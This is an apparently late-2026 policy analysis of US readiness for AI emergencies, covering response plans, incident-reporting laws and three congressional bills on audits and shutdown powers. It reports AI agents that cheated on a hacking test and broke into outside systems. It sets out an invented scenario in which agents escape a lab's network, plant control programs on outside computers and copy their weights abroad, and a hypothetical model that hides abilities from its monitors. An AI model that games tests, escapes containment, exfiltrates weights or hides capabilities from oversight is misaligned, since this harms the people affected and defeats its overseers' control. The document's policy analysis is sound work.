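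Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to do three things in the first 48 hours after signs of runaway AI research: halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national-security experts. The halt is the weak part of this plan, because no existing law clearly lets a president order one. To bring the experts together, officials mainly need to know whom to call, and Wasil and colleagues sensibly asked for written plans with contact details for AI companies and computing providers.

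The table sets the paper's ten recommendations against the position in early December 2026.

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with laboratory staff | No government programme; METR interviewed OpenAI staff as a private evaluator |
| A hotline staffed by AI specialists | A committee of the Super Intelligence Force is working on warning channels |
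| Government auditors inside laboratories | Private evaluators only, at the companies' invitation |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | Partly met by the Force, which may be temporary |
| More expertise in government | Mixed: the NSA has a larger role, while CAISI lost its new head within days |
| Plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers | No public plan |
| Emergency drills | CISA has promised to modernize its exercises in general |
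| Protection of model weights | Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to help; no binding standard |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | The Force has divided up its own work, but responsibility for frontier AI as a whole is still in dispute |
| International coordination | The United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 |

The written plan would have been one of the cheapest items on the list. A classified plan may exist, but hospitals and state officials could not follow a plan they had never seen.

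China has gone further in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Official guidance from September 2025 defines four levels of severity for such incidents and sets out what to do before, during and after one. But the paper also finds that China's AI rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security failures, so the country may be no better prepared for a catastrophe.

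### Federal plans and emergency law

The main federal plan for a large cyberattack is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. It follows a directive President Barack Obama issued that year to divide the work among agencies. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect and repair their systems, and the director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence. In a significant incident, they form a joint group to coordinate the response.

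The plan is ten years old and out of date. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024, but that December it published only a draft for public comment, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), labelled "pre-decisional". The comment period has closed, but CISA does not appear to have issued a final version, so officials would enter an AI emergency with the old plan. Even the draft would not be enough, because CISA acknowledges in it that the country needs additional plans for more specific problems, as SecurityWeek reported.

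The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, provides money, supplies and staff. It defines an emergency broadly, as any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. Its definition of a major disaster is narrower, covering only natural catastrophes, such as hurricanes, and fires, floods or explosions from any cause.

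A cyberattack that cut off a city's power could easily qualify as an emergency, but it would probably be a major disaster only if it caused a fire, flood or explosion. More kinds of aid are available for a major disaster, including money to rebuild public facilities. Spending on an emergency is initially limited to $5 million, although the president can exceed that if the danger continues and he reports to Congress.

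A governor normally has to request an emergency declaration under the Stafford Act, but the president can issue one on his own where the federal government has primary responsibility. The declaration would let him send generators and medical staff to a hospital, but not order a cloud company to disconnect a server.

A 2021 law is a closer fit. It lets the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the national cyber director, declare a "significant incident" and draw on a fund to help victims recover. Congress provided $100 million for the fund over five years, which would cover only a small fraction of the losses in the kind of attack Dario Amodei has warned about, one that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

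Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short passage on incident response. Under it, NIST and CAISI are to work with industry so that emergency cyber teams have standards, methods and portable equipment suited to AI. CISA is to revise its incident playbooks to cover AI systems and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their AI chiefs. The plan also encourages companies and agencies to share information about flaws in AI systems, and calls for a Department of Homeland Security centre to share AI threat information with operators of critical infrastructure.

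These instructions are useful, but they mainly cover cases where an AI system that an agency uses fails or is attacked. They offer little guidance on an AI system that attacks others on its own initiative.

The plan set no deadlines for this work, and progress is hard to follow. In February 2026 officials announced that they were developing a framework for collaboration on AI security, and CISA has since created a new body for sharing information with infrastructure operators, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). It is unclear whether either is the centre that the plan described, or whether CISA has rewritten its playbooks. CAISI's troubles in 2026 probably hindered its part of the work.

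### Who has to report an incident

Most victims of a cyberattack do not yet have to report it to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will change this once CISA issues the rule implementing it. CISA missed the rule's legal deadline in October 2025 and its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

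CISA estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" because it would add to dozens of existing reporting rules rather than replace them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). His complaint is reasonable, since a hospital under attack should not have to fill in several forms. But the rule's delay has left the government relying on voluntary reports during a year of unusually serious attacks.

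The rule puts the duty to report on the victim of an attack. In a repeat of the July attack, it might require a company in Hugging Face's position to report the break-in. A laboratory in OpenAI's position would have a clear duty to report only if the agents had also compromised its own systems.

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a frontier developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and 15 days to report other critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

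| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; otherwise 15 days | For the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police; otherwise the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | New York State | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
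| CIRCIA, as proposed | Infrastructure operators and larger companies in 16 sectors | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Final rule not known to be published |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance with EU law |

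Federal responders might not see the state reports. Under SB 53, a company could send its 24-hour warning to a local police department instead of the FBI. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. Neither state law names CISA as a recipient. An agreement between CISA and the two states could fix this without a new law.

The definitions are a bigger problem than the deadlines. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 23 August recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, concludes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. Officials would most want to hear about incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet, but under SB 53, for example, a loss of control that causes no death or injury counts as a critical safety incident only if it meets another part of the definition.

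### Who would act on the reports

CISA would receive many of the reports. Over the past two years, cuts have affected about a third of its staff, according to Nextgov, cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). After the November outages, the White House lifted limits on the agency's hiring. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that CISA now plans to hire 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. New employees need time to learn the work, so the agency will probably be weaker this winter than the hiring figures suggest.

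The leadership is also unsettled. In November Trump removed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and said he "didn't think that person was good enough". Jay Clayton is filling in until the Senate considers Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Holding three jobs could let him decide faster, since he has fewer people to consult, but he would be very hard to replace during a long emergency.

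On 9 November, CISA released a more detailed incident form that uses standard terms for attackers' methods, so that its analysts can connect attacks that look unrelated. That would be valuable if hundreds of AI agents were attacking different companies at once. But the incident types MeriTalk lists from the form are malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. A victim could report an AI agent's break-in as hacking, but the form might not prompt anyone to ask whether there was a human attacker.

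Federal agencies also have new instructions for logging network activity, which should help them spot intruders sooner. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, is less confident about repairing flaws as fast as AI now finds them. He said in May that "we're just not going to be able to keep up using traditional mechanisms", according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026). He was particularly worried about open-source software.

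### Proposals for stronger defenses

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. It notes that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, suggested $50 million to $100 million. The Institute for Progress considers CAISI's independence more important than its size, and wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The direct line is the best part of the proposal for an emergency, because an engineer's warning would more quickly reach someone who can act on it.

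It also calls for the White House to define each agency's role. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the central source of expertise. CAISI would advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on biological risks, the NSA and CISA on cyber risks, and the Treasury on financial risks. This would partly reverse the June order, which gives the NSA the main role in evaluating models.

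On cyber defense, it estimates that Chinese organizations will be able to make wide use of a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Its proposals include a three-year national program to give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools for finding and repairing flaws in open-source code, and a project to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into a safer programming language before 2030. These are good ideas, but by its estimate attackers will have such models years before the translation is complete. A shared system to let internet, cloud and security companies track AI attacks across thousands of targets might be more useful in the near term, though nobody has built one.

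The government also has no obvious place to keep a dangerous model. The Institute for Progress suggests a highly secure data centre to which a laboratory could transfer its weights if necessary. It cites estimates by RAND, a research organization, of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration site and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one.

Biological defense is harder, because an attacker mostly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment. The best-known safeguard is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and whether the requested DNA matches something dangerous. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make screening compulsory through an amendment to a biotechnology bill. Trump called for a revised federal screening framework in a May 2025 executive order, and the think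 tank was still asking for that framework more than a year later.

Screening could miss a dangerous order because, as Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024, AI might help someone design a pathogen whose genetic sequence differs from those of known weapons. The Institute for Progress therefore also proposes that the CDC spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system. It would sequence all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals, so it could detect unlisted pathogens. Stockpiled respirators, and factories ready to produce vaccines and drugs, would then help contain an outbreak.

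The evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier is still weak. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, researchers had not measured a significant benefit to novices, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. But the early-warning system would also detect a natural epidemic, so money spent on it would not be wasted if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

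### A constructed scenario: agents on outside computers

The following scenario is invented, and the response is based on the laws and plans in force in early December 2026. A laboratory in California leaves several hundred AI agents working overnight to find software flaws, with no employee watching them. Without being told to, some of the agents use a flaw in a common open-source program to leave the laboratory's network. They then install small control programs, also without instruction, on computers belonging to a hospital group, a payroll company and several customers of a cloud provider.

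The control programs are easy to copy, but the model that directs them is very large and runs on specialized chips. If the agents have not copied the model's weights, each program has to keep contacting the laboratory's servers for instructions, and the laboratory could stop them all by switching off the model.

In the first hour, the payroll company's security software raises an alarm, and the staff assume that a criminal has broken in. No federal official knows about the attack. The laboratory could switch off its model, the cloud provider could suspend accounts under its contracts, and the hospital could disconnect its network, all without government permission. The response fails at detection because the laboratory, the only company that could stop the whole attack, does not know that the agents are its own.

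By the end of the first day, the hospital is sending ambulances elsewhere. It calls the FBI, and the payroll company reports its attack to CISA, though CIRCIA doesn't yet require either to report. CISA's analysts notice that the attacks used the same flaw. The agency can warn other private companies, which can ignore the warning, and help victims who ask. The Department of Homeland Security can order civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect their systems.

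The laboratory now realizes what has happened. Lives are at risk, so SB 53 gives it 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. If it calls the local police, the warning may take another day to reach anyone who knows that the FBI and CISA are looking for the cause.

Since 2016, federal court rules have let the FBI ask a single judge to approve a remote search of hacked computers in many parts of the country. In 2021 the bureau used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American email servers without first asking the owners. While investigators suspect a human hacker, they can probably get a similar warrant. The legal case becomes weaker once the laboratory explains that its AI agents acted alone, because nobody intended a crime. Trump's authorization in August for joint cyber strikes with private firms would not help, because it covers foreign attackers, according to Infosecurity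 Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

Somebody also has to decide whether to ask the laboratory to switch off the model, even though other hospitals and perhaps the Pentagon are using it. The 2016 plan does not say who should weigh the disruption to those users. Officials could spend hours arguing about the decision, and if the laboratory refused to switch the model off, it is uncertain whether they could compel it to.

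Suppose the laboratory agrees on the second day and most of the programs stop. Later in the week, investigators find that one group of agents copied the weights to a rented data centre abroad. Switching off the original model does not affect that copy. The FBI can ask the data centre's owner or the local police for help, and diplomats can try to get help if the country is unfriendly, but no American official can order the machines to be switched off.

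The president could declare a Stafford Act emergency and send staff and equipment to the hospitals, and the secretary of homeland security could open the recovery fund. The hospitals would begin restoring their systems from backups, but no agency has the job of certifying that the backups are clean. The records may not show whether they are, because the agents could have altered them. A week after the attack, nobody could say with confidence that every copy of the agents was gone.

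### General resilience or plans for AI?

General resilience would have helped at every stage of this scenario. A hospital with up-to-date software might have kept the agents out, and one with offline backups and staff who had practiced working on paper could have kept treating patients. These measures work whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system. Officials who think the talk of AI catastrophe is a hoax can also support them, because they protect against ransomware.

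Some problems in the scenario, however, arise only with AI, and a hospital's backups would not solve them. Responders had to work out whose model was behind the attack, whether its weights had been copied outside the laboratory, and what else would fail if the laboratory switched the model off. They would also have to avoid using the same model in their own investigation.

The main objection to AI-specific plans is that officials may prepare for the wrong emergency. Wasil and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI system gradually wins the trust of a company's executives. The real incident in July began when agents tried to cheat on a hacking test. A plan with triggers based on the scenario might have missed the July incident. It would be safer to write the plan around decisions common to many AI emergencies, such as who can reach each laboratory at night and who may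 ask for a shutdown.

Such a plan could be a short annex to the national cyber plan. Writing it would cost almost nothing compared with repairing the country's software, so most of the money should go to general resilience, but there is no reason to delay the annex until that work is finished.

The government may end up with too little general preparedness and too little preparedness for AI emergencies. In its strategy of 26 October, CISA says it will "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. That is a defensible choice for an agency short of staff, but a small hospital could lose help it now relies on. The Vanguard USA, citing Utility Dive, reports that AI gets little attention in the strategy.

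CISA has until about 25 December to begin reviewing its services, and has not said which ones will shrink. It also plans to modernize its exercises, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). It could start with an unannounced night-time drill involving the laboratories, which would be cheap and would quickly show whether anyone can be reached at that hour.

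## What Congress would need to add

The president can already do much to prepare the country for an AI emergency, but his power over the laboratories is much less secure. No federal law clearly requires a laboratory to report that it has lost control of a model, lets officials inspect the laboratory at short notice, or lets them stop a model that Americans run on American computers.

In May, Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI complained in The Washington Times (2026) that no agency had authority to review models before release and that no statute defined "too dangerous to release". The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic did not define the phrase either.

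Three bills, each with sponsors from both parties, would fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines reporting, audits and a power to suspend models. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses on shutting down a system after something has gone wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test models.

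### Which companies would have duties

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's reporting order. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model no later than its release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

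Larger developers would have more duties. A company that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it does. It would also have to send the department a summary, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, the annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verification organization judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. This partly answers the complaint that auditors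 would only check companies against their own promises.

The incident rule would probably have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI realized on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so it would have had until about 23 July to tell the department. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a company could exploit that.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers fewer companies. It applies to those selling access to a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. They would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and report serious incidents within 15 days, which is slow for an emergency. A separate bill from Moran sets a seven-day deadline, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill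 switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone developing a system above 10²⁶ operations for commercial use, regardless of revenue, to take part in the Energy Department's testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request.

Officials could not easily lower either bill's computing threshold. Under one bill, the energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold, neither department could promptly bring that model under the law.

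### Who could go inside

None of these bills would give government examiners a general power to enter a laboratory within hours or days. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to continuous inspection. Under it, a verification organization would have access to a company's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. The Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident, and read the full report and the evidence behind it.

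In the July text, these examiners are private organizations that the department licenses and the company hires, although the Los Angeles Times described them as government auditors. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. A team that already knew a company's systems could investigate an alarm quickly, but the first assessments would not have to begin until a year after the department licensed an organization able to do them.

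The AI Kill Switch Act mentions on-site inspection as a way to verify that a company has obeyed a shutdown order. At other times, officials could subpoena documents and testimony. If a company refused entry, officials would still have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Energy Department obtain the model itself instead of sending anyone into a laboratory. The department's experts could test the weights for as long as they liked, but they might learn less than inspectors on site would about how the company's staff and agents had been using the model. A department that held the weights of every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies.

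### Who could order a halt

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The procedure has five steps:

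1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. He must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The department must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
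3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order containing written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it if he makes new findings.
5. Once there is a final order, the company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

This is much better than the June order against Anthropic because the targeted company would receive written reasons, a description of any repairs that would remove the danger, and criteria for lifting the order. But the secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, and courts could review one only on constitutional grounds until it became final. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore end before any judge had considered whether the evidence justified it.

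Section 8 would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to use export controls instead would need a different main reason, such as espionage. This limit would give companies some protection from improvised orders. Oddly, a president who cited a less urgent danger could still use whatever other powers he has.

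Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown only after an incident. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from a system's unintended conduct would qualify, as would a loss of control, interference with an instruction to shut down, or a system hiding its abilities from a monitoring mechanism.

The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", which is a serious weakness because the July attack began in a test. OpenAI could cite the exclusion to refuse the order, though the government could answer that the agents had left the controlled environment. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Lieu and Moran may not have had such a case in mind. In August, Lieu cited unauthorized hacks as a reason to pass the bill within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs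 to be passed this year*, 2026). He should narrow the exclusion so that it doesn't cover tests that affect outside computers.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would ban developers from releasing a model if they had not cooperated with the testing. However, it would not let the Energy Department fail a model, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release one that the department's own experts considered dangerous.

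| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Companies above the $100 million computing and $500 million revenue thresholds | Developers above 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Incident reports, safety frameworks, audits | Shutdown capability, incident reports | Testing; code, data and weights on request |
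| Inspection | Licensed private organizations, for the largest developers | Officials, to check compliance with an order | No right of entry |
| Power to halt | Development, release or internal use | Operation of the system, after an incident | Release, if the developer has not cooperated |
| Penalties | Generally up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an order, with up to ten years in prison if wilful | Up to $2 million a day; up to $20 million for defying an order | At least $1 million a day |
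| Appeal | Hearing at the department, then district court | Petition within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days; appeals court within 60 days | No special procedure |

A fine of $1 million a day would hardly trouble a company the size of OpenAI. Its executives would probably worry more about prison.

### What OpenAI and Amodei proposed

Two developers made their own proposals in June, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls on Congress to make CAISI a permanent, properly funded institution. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

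OpenAI also wants CAISI to certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine powerful models in internal use. They would focus particularly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In return for these federal rules, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the plan depends on certified assessors and agreed ways to measure recursive self-improvement and loss of control, none of which exist yet. Because these could take years to develop and Congress could override state laws in a day, Khan warns of a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system.

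OpenAI wrote that Congress should override state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", so it does not ask for a gap between the two. But Congress might well create one by putting both parts in the same bill. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does so, because it sets no delay for overriding state laws but gives large developers a year to adopt their frameworks. The override applies to laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, so lawyers could also argue for years about whether California's existing law survives.

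Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. That is a good point, but the government would have to find the experts.

On 10 June, Dario Amodei proposed a stronger system, in which any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need an outside assessment before its public launch (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’*, 2026). The assessment would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research in dangerous fields and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs.

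Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the proposal looked like an attempt by a market leader to "freeze the market". Khan's objection about measurement may be more serious. CAISI could give useful advice based on an imperfect test, but a regulator that blocks a product needs a test that will stand up in court.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory about as large as OpenAI sells its older models. It has no plans to release its new model, but uses it to help write the next one. An engineer discovers that the new model has been hiding some of its abilities from the company's monitoring software.

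The FRONTIER Act would give the government the most options. The company would have to report the deception within 72 hours if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The engineer could also report it confidentially, because the bill opens the reporting channel to members of the public. The Commerce Department could then demand an extra assessment, or the secretary could suspend the model's internal use the same day. His order would normally cover any later model trained substantially on the first one's outputs. But to suspend the model, he would have to decide that a catastrophe was imminent, and the model's concealment might not be enough to prove that.

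Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the concealment could justify a shutdown order if it happened outside a test. The company might argue that the Act covers only the systems it sells, since the definition of a covered company refers to making "such technology" available to others. A court could reject that reading, but a laboratory that sold nothing would clearly be outside the Act.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department obtain the model's weights and test it. The department could not stop the laboratory from using the model internally, because the bill's ban on release applies only when a developer gives someone outside the company access.

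OpenAI's periodic assessors might notice the problem, but nobody would have the power to act on it. Amodei's June plan, as SiliconANGLE describes it, would not require assessment of a model the company never launched. The power to halt development that he called for on 30 November would cover this case.

### The Senate talks and the midterms

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, seemed willing to legislate in September. He said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he said that Trump was "not really dug in" against them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

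Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far a bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November he was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

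The three bills have not advanced much either. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and Lieu was planning to push for his own bill in the new Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was referred to committee in September 2025, and the Senate had taken no further action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Any of the three that this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will die, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

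The midterms gave Democrats control of the committees that decide which bills advance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law, which would remove most of the gap Khan warns about. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement.

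But Democrats cannot pass such a bill alone. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, with at least 259 House members of their own, up to 31 House Republicans. Trahan might get a stronger bill by dropping Obernolte, but she would lose the Republican best placed to win over others in his party.

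Lawmakers still disagree about state laws and about whether to create a new Senate committee on AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House issued in March. That could make Trump more willing to sign a bill. But the framework goals AP lists, such as protecting children and limiting electricity costs, would not give officials any of the missing powers over laboratories.

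### Do laws come too late?

Congress has a poor record on AI. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on it. Bills on election deception, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Even after Congress passes a law, agencies need time to write the rules. If the FRONTIER Act became law in June 2027, large developers would have until June 2028 to publish their safety frameworks, and the models would have changed several times by then.

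Executive orders are much quicker than legislation but easy to revoke, and Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. Companies that expect an order to be revoked after the next election have little reason to build expensive systems to comply with it.

The bigger problem is that an executive order is faster than legislation only when the president already has the power to act. Lieu makes this argument about the June shutdown, when officials had to use a trade law "never designed for AI emergencies". He is right that an emergency is a bad time to work out the procedure.

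A law would only partly solve the problem if the president did not want to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary "may" suspend a model but does not have to. The act's reporting and audit duties would be harder to neglect, because state attorneys general who opted in could sue companies that violated them.

Congress could also reduce the delay by passing the most urgent parts first. Section 8 has no waiting period, and the secretary could use it before anyone had agreed on standard tests. Incident reporting would need only a secure channel and clear definitions. A short bill with only these two parts could take effect long before the system of licensed assessors was ready. But it would be harder to negotiate, because OpenAI and some of the FRONTIER Act's supporters want a single national standard as part of the deal.
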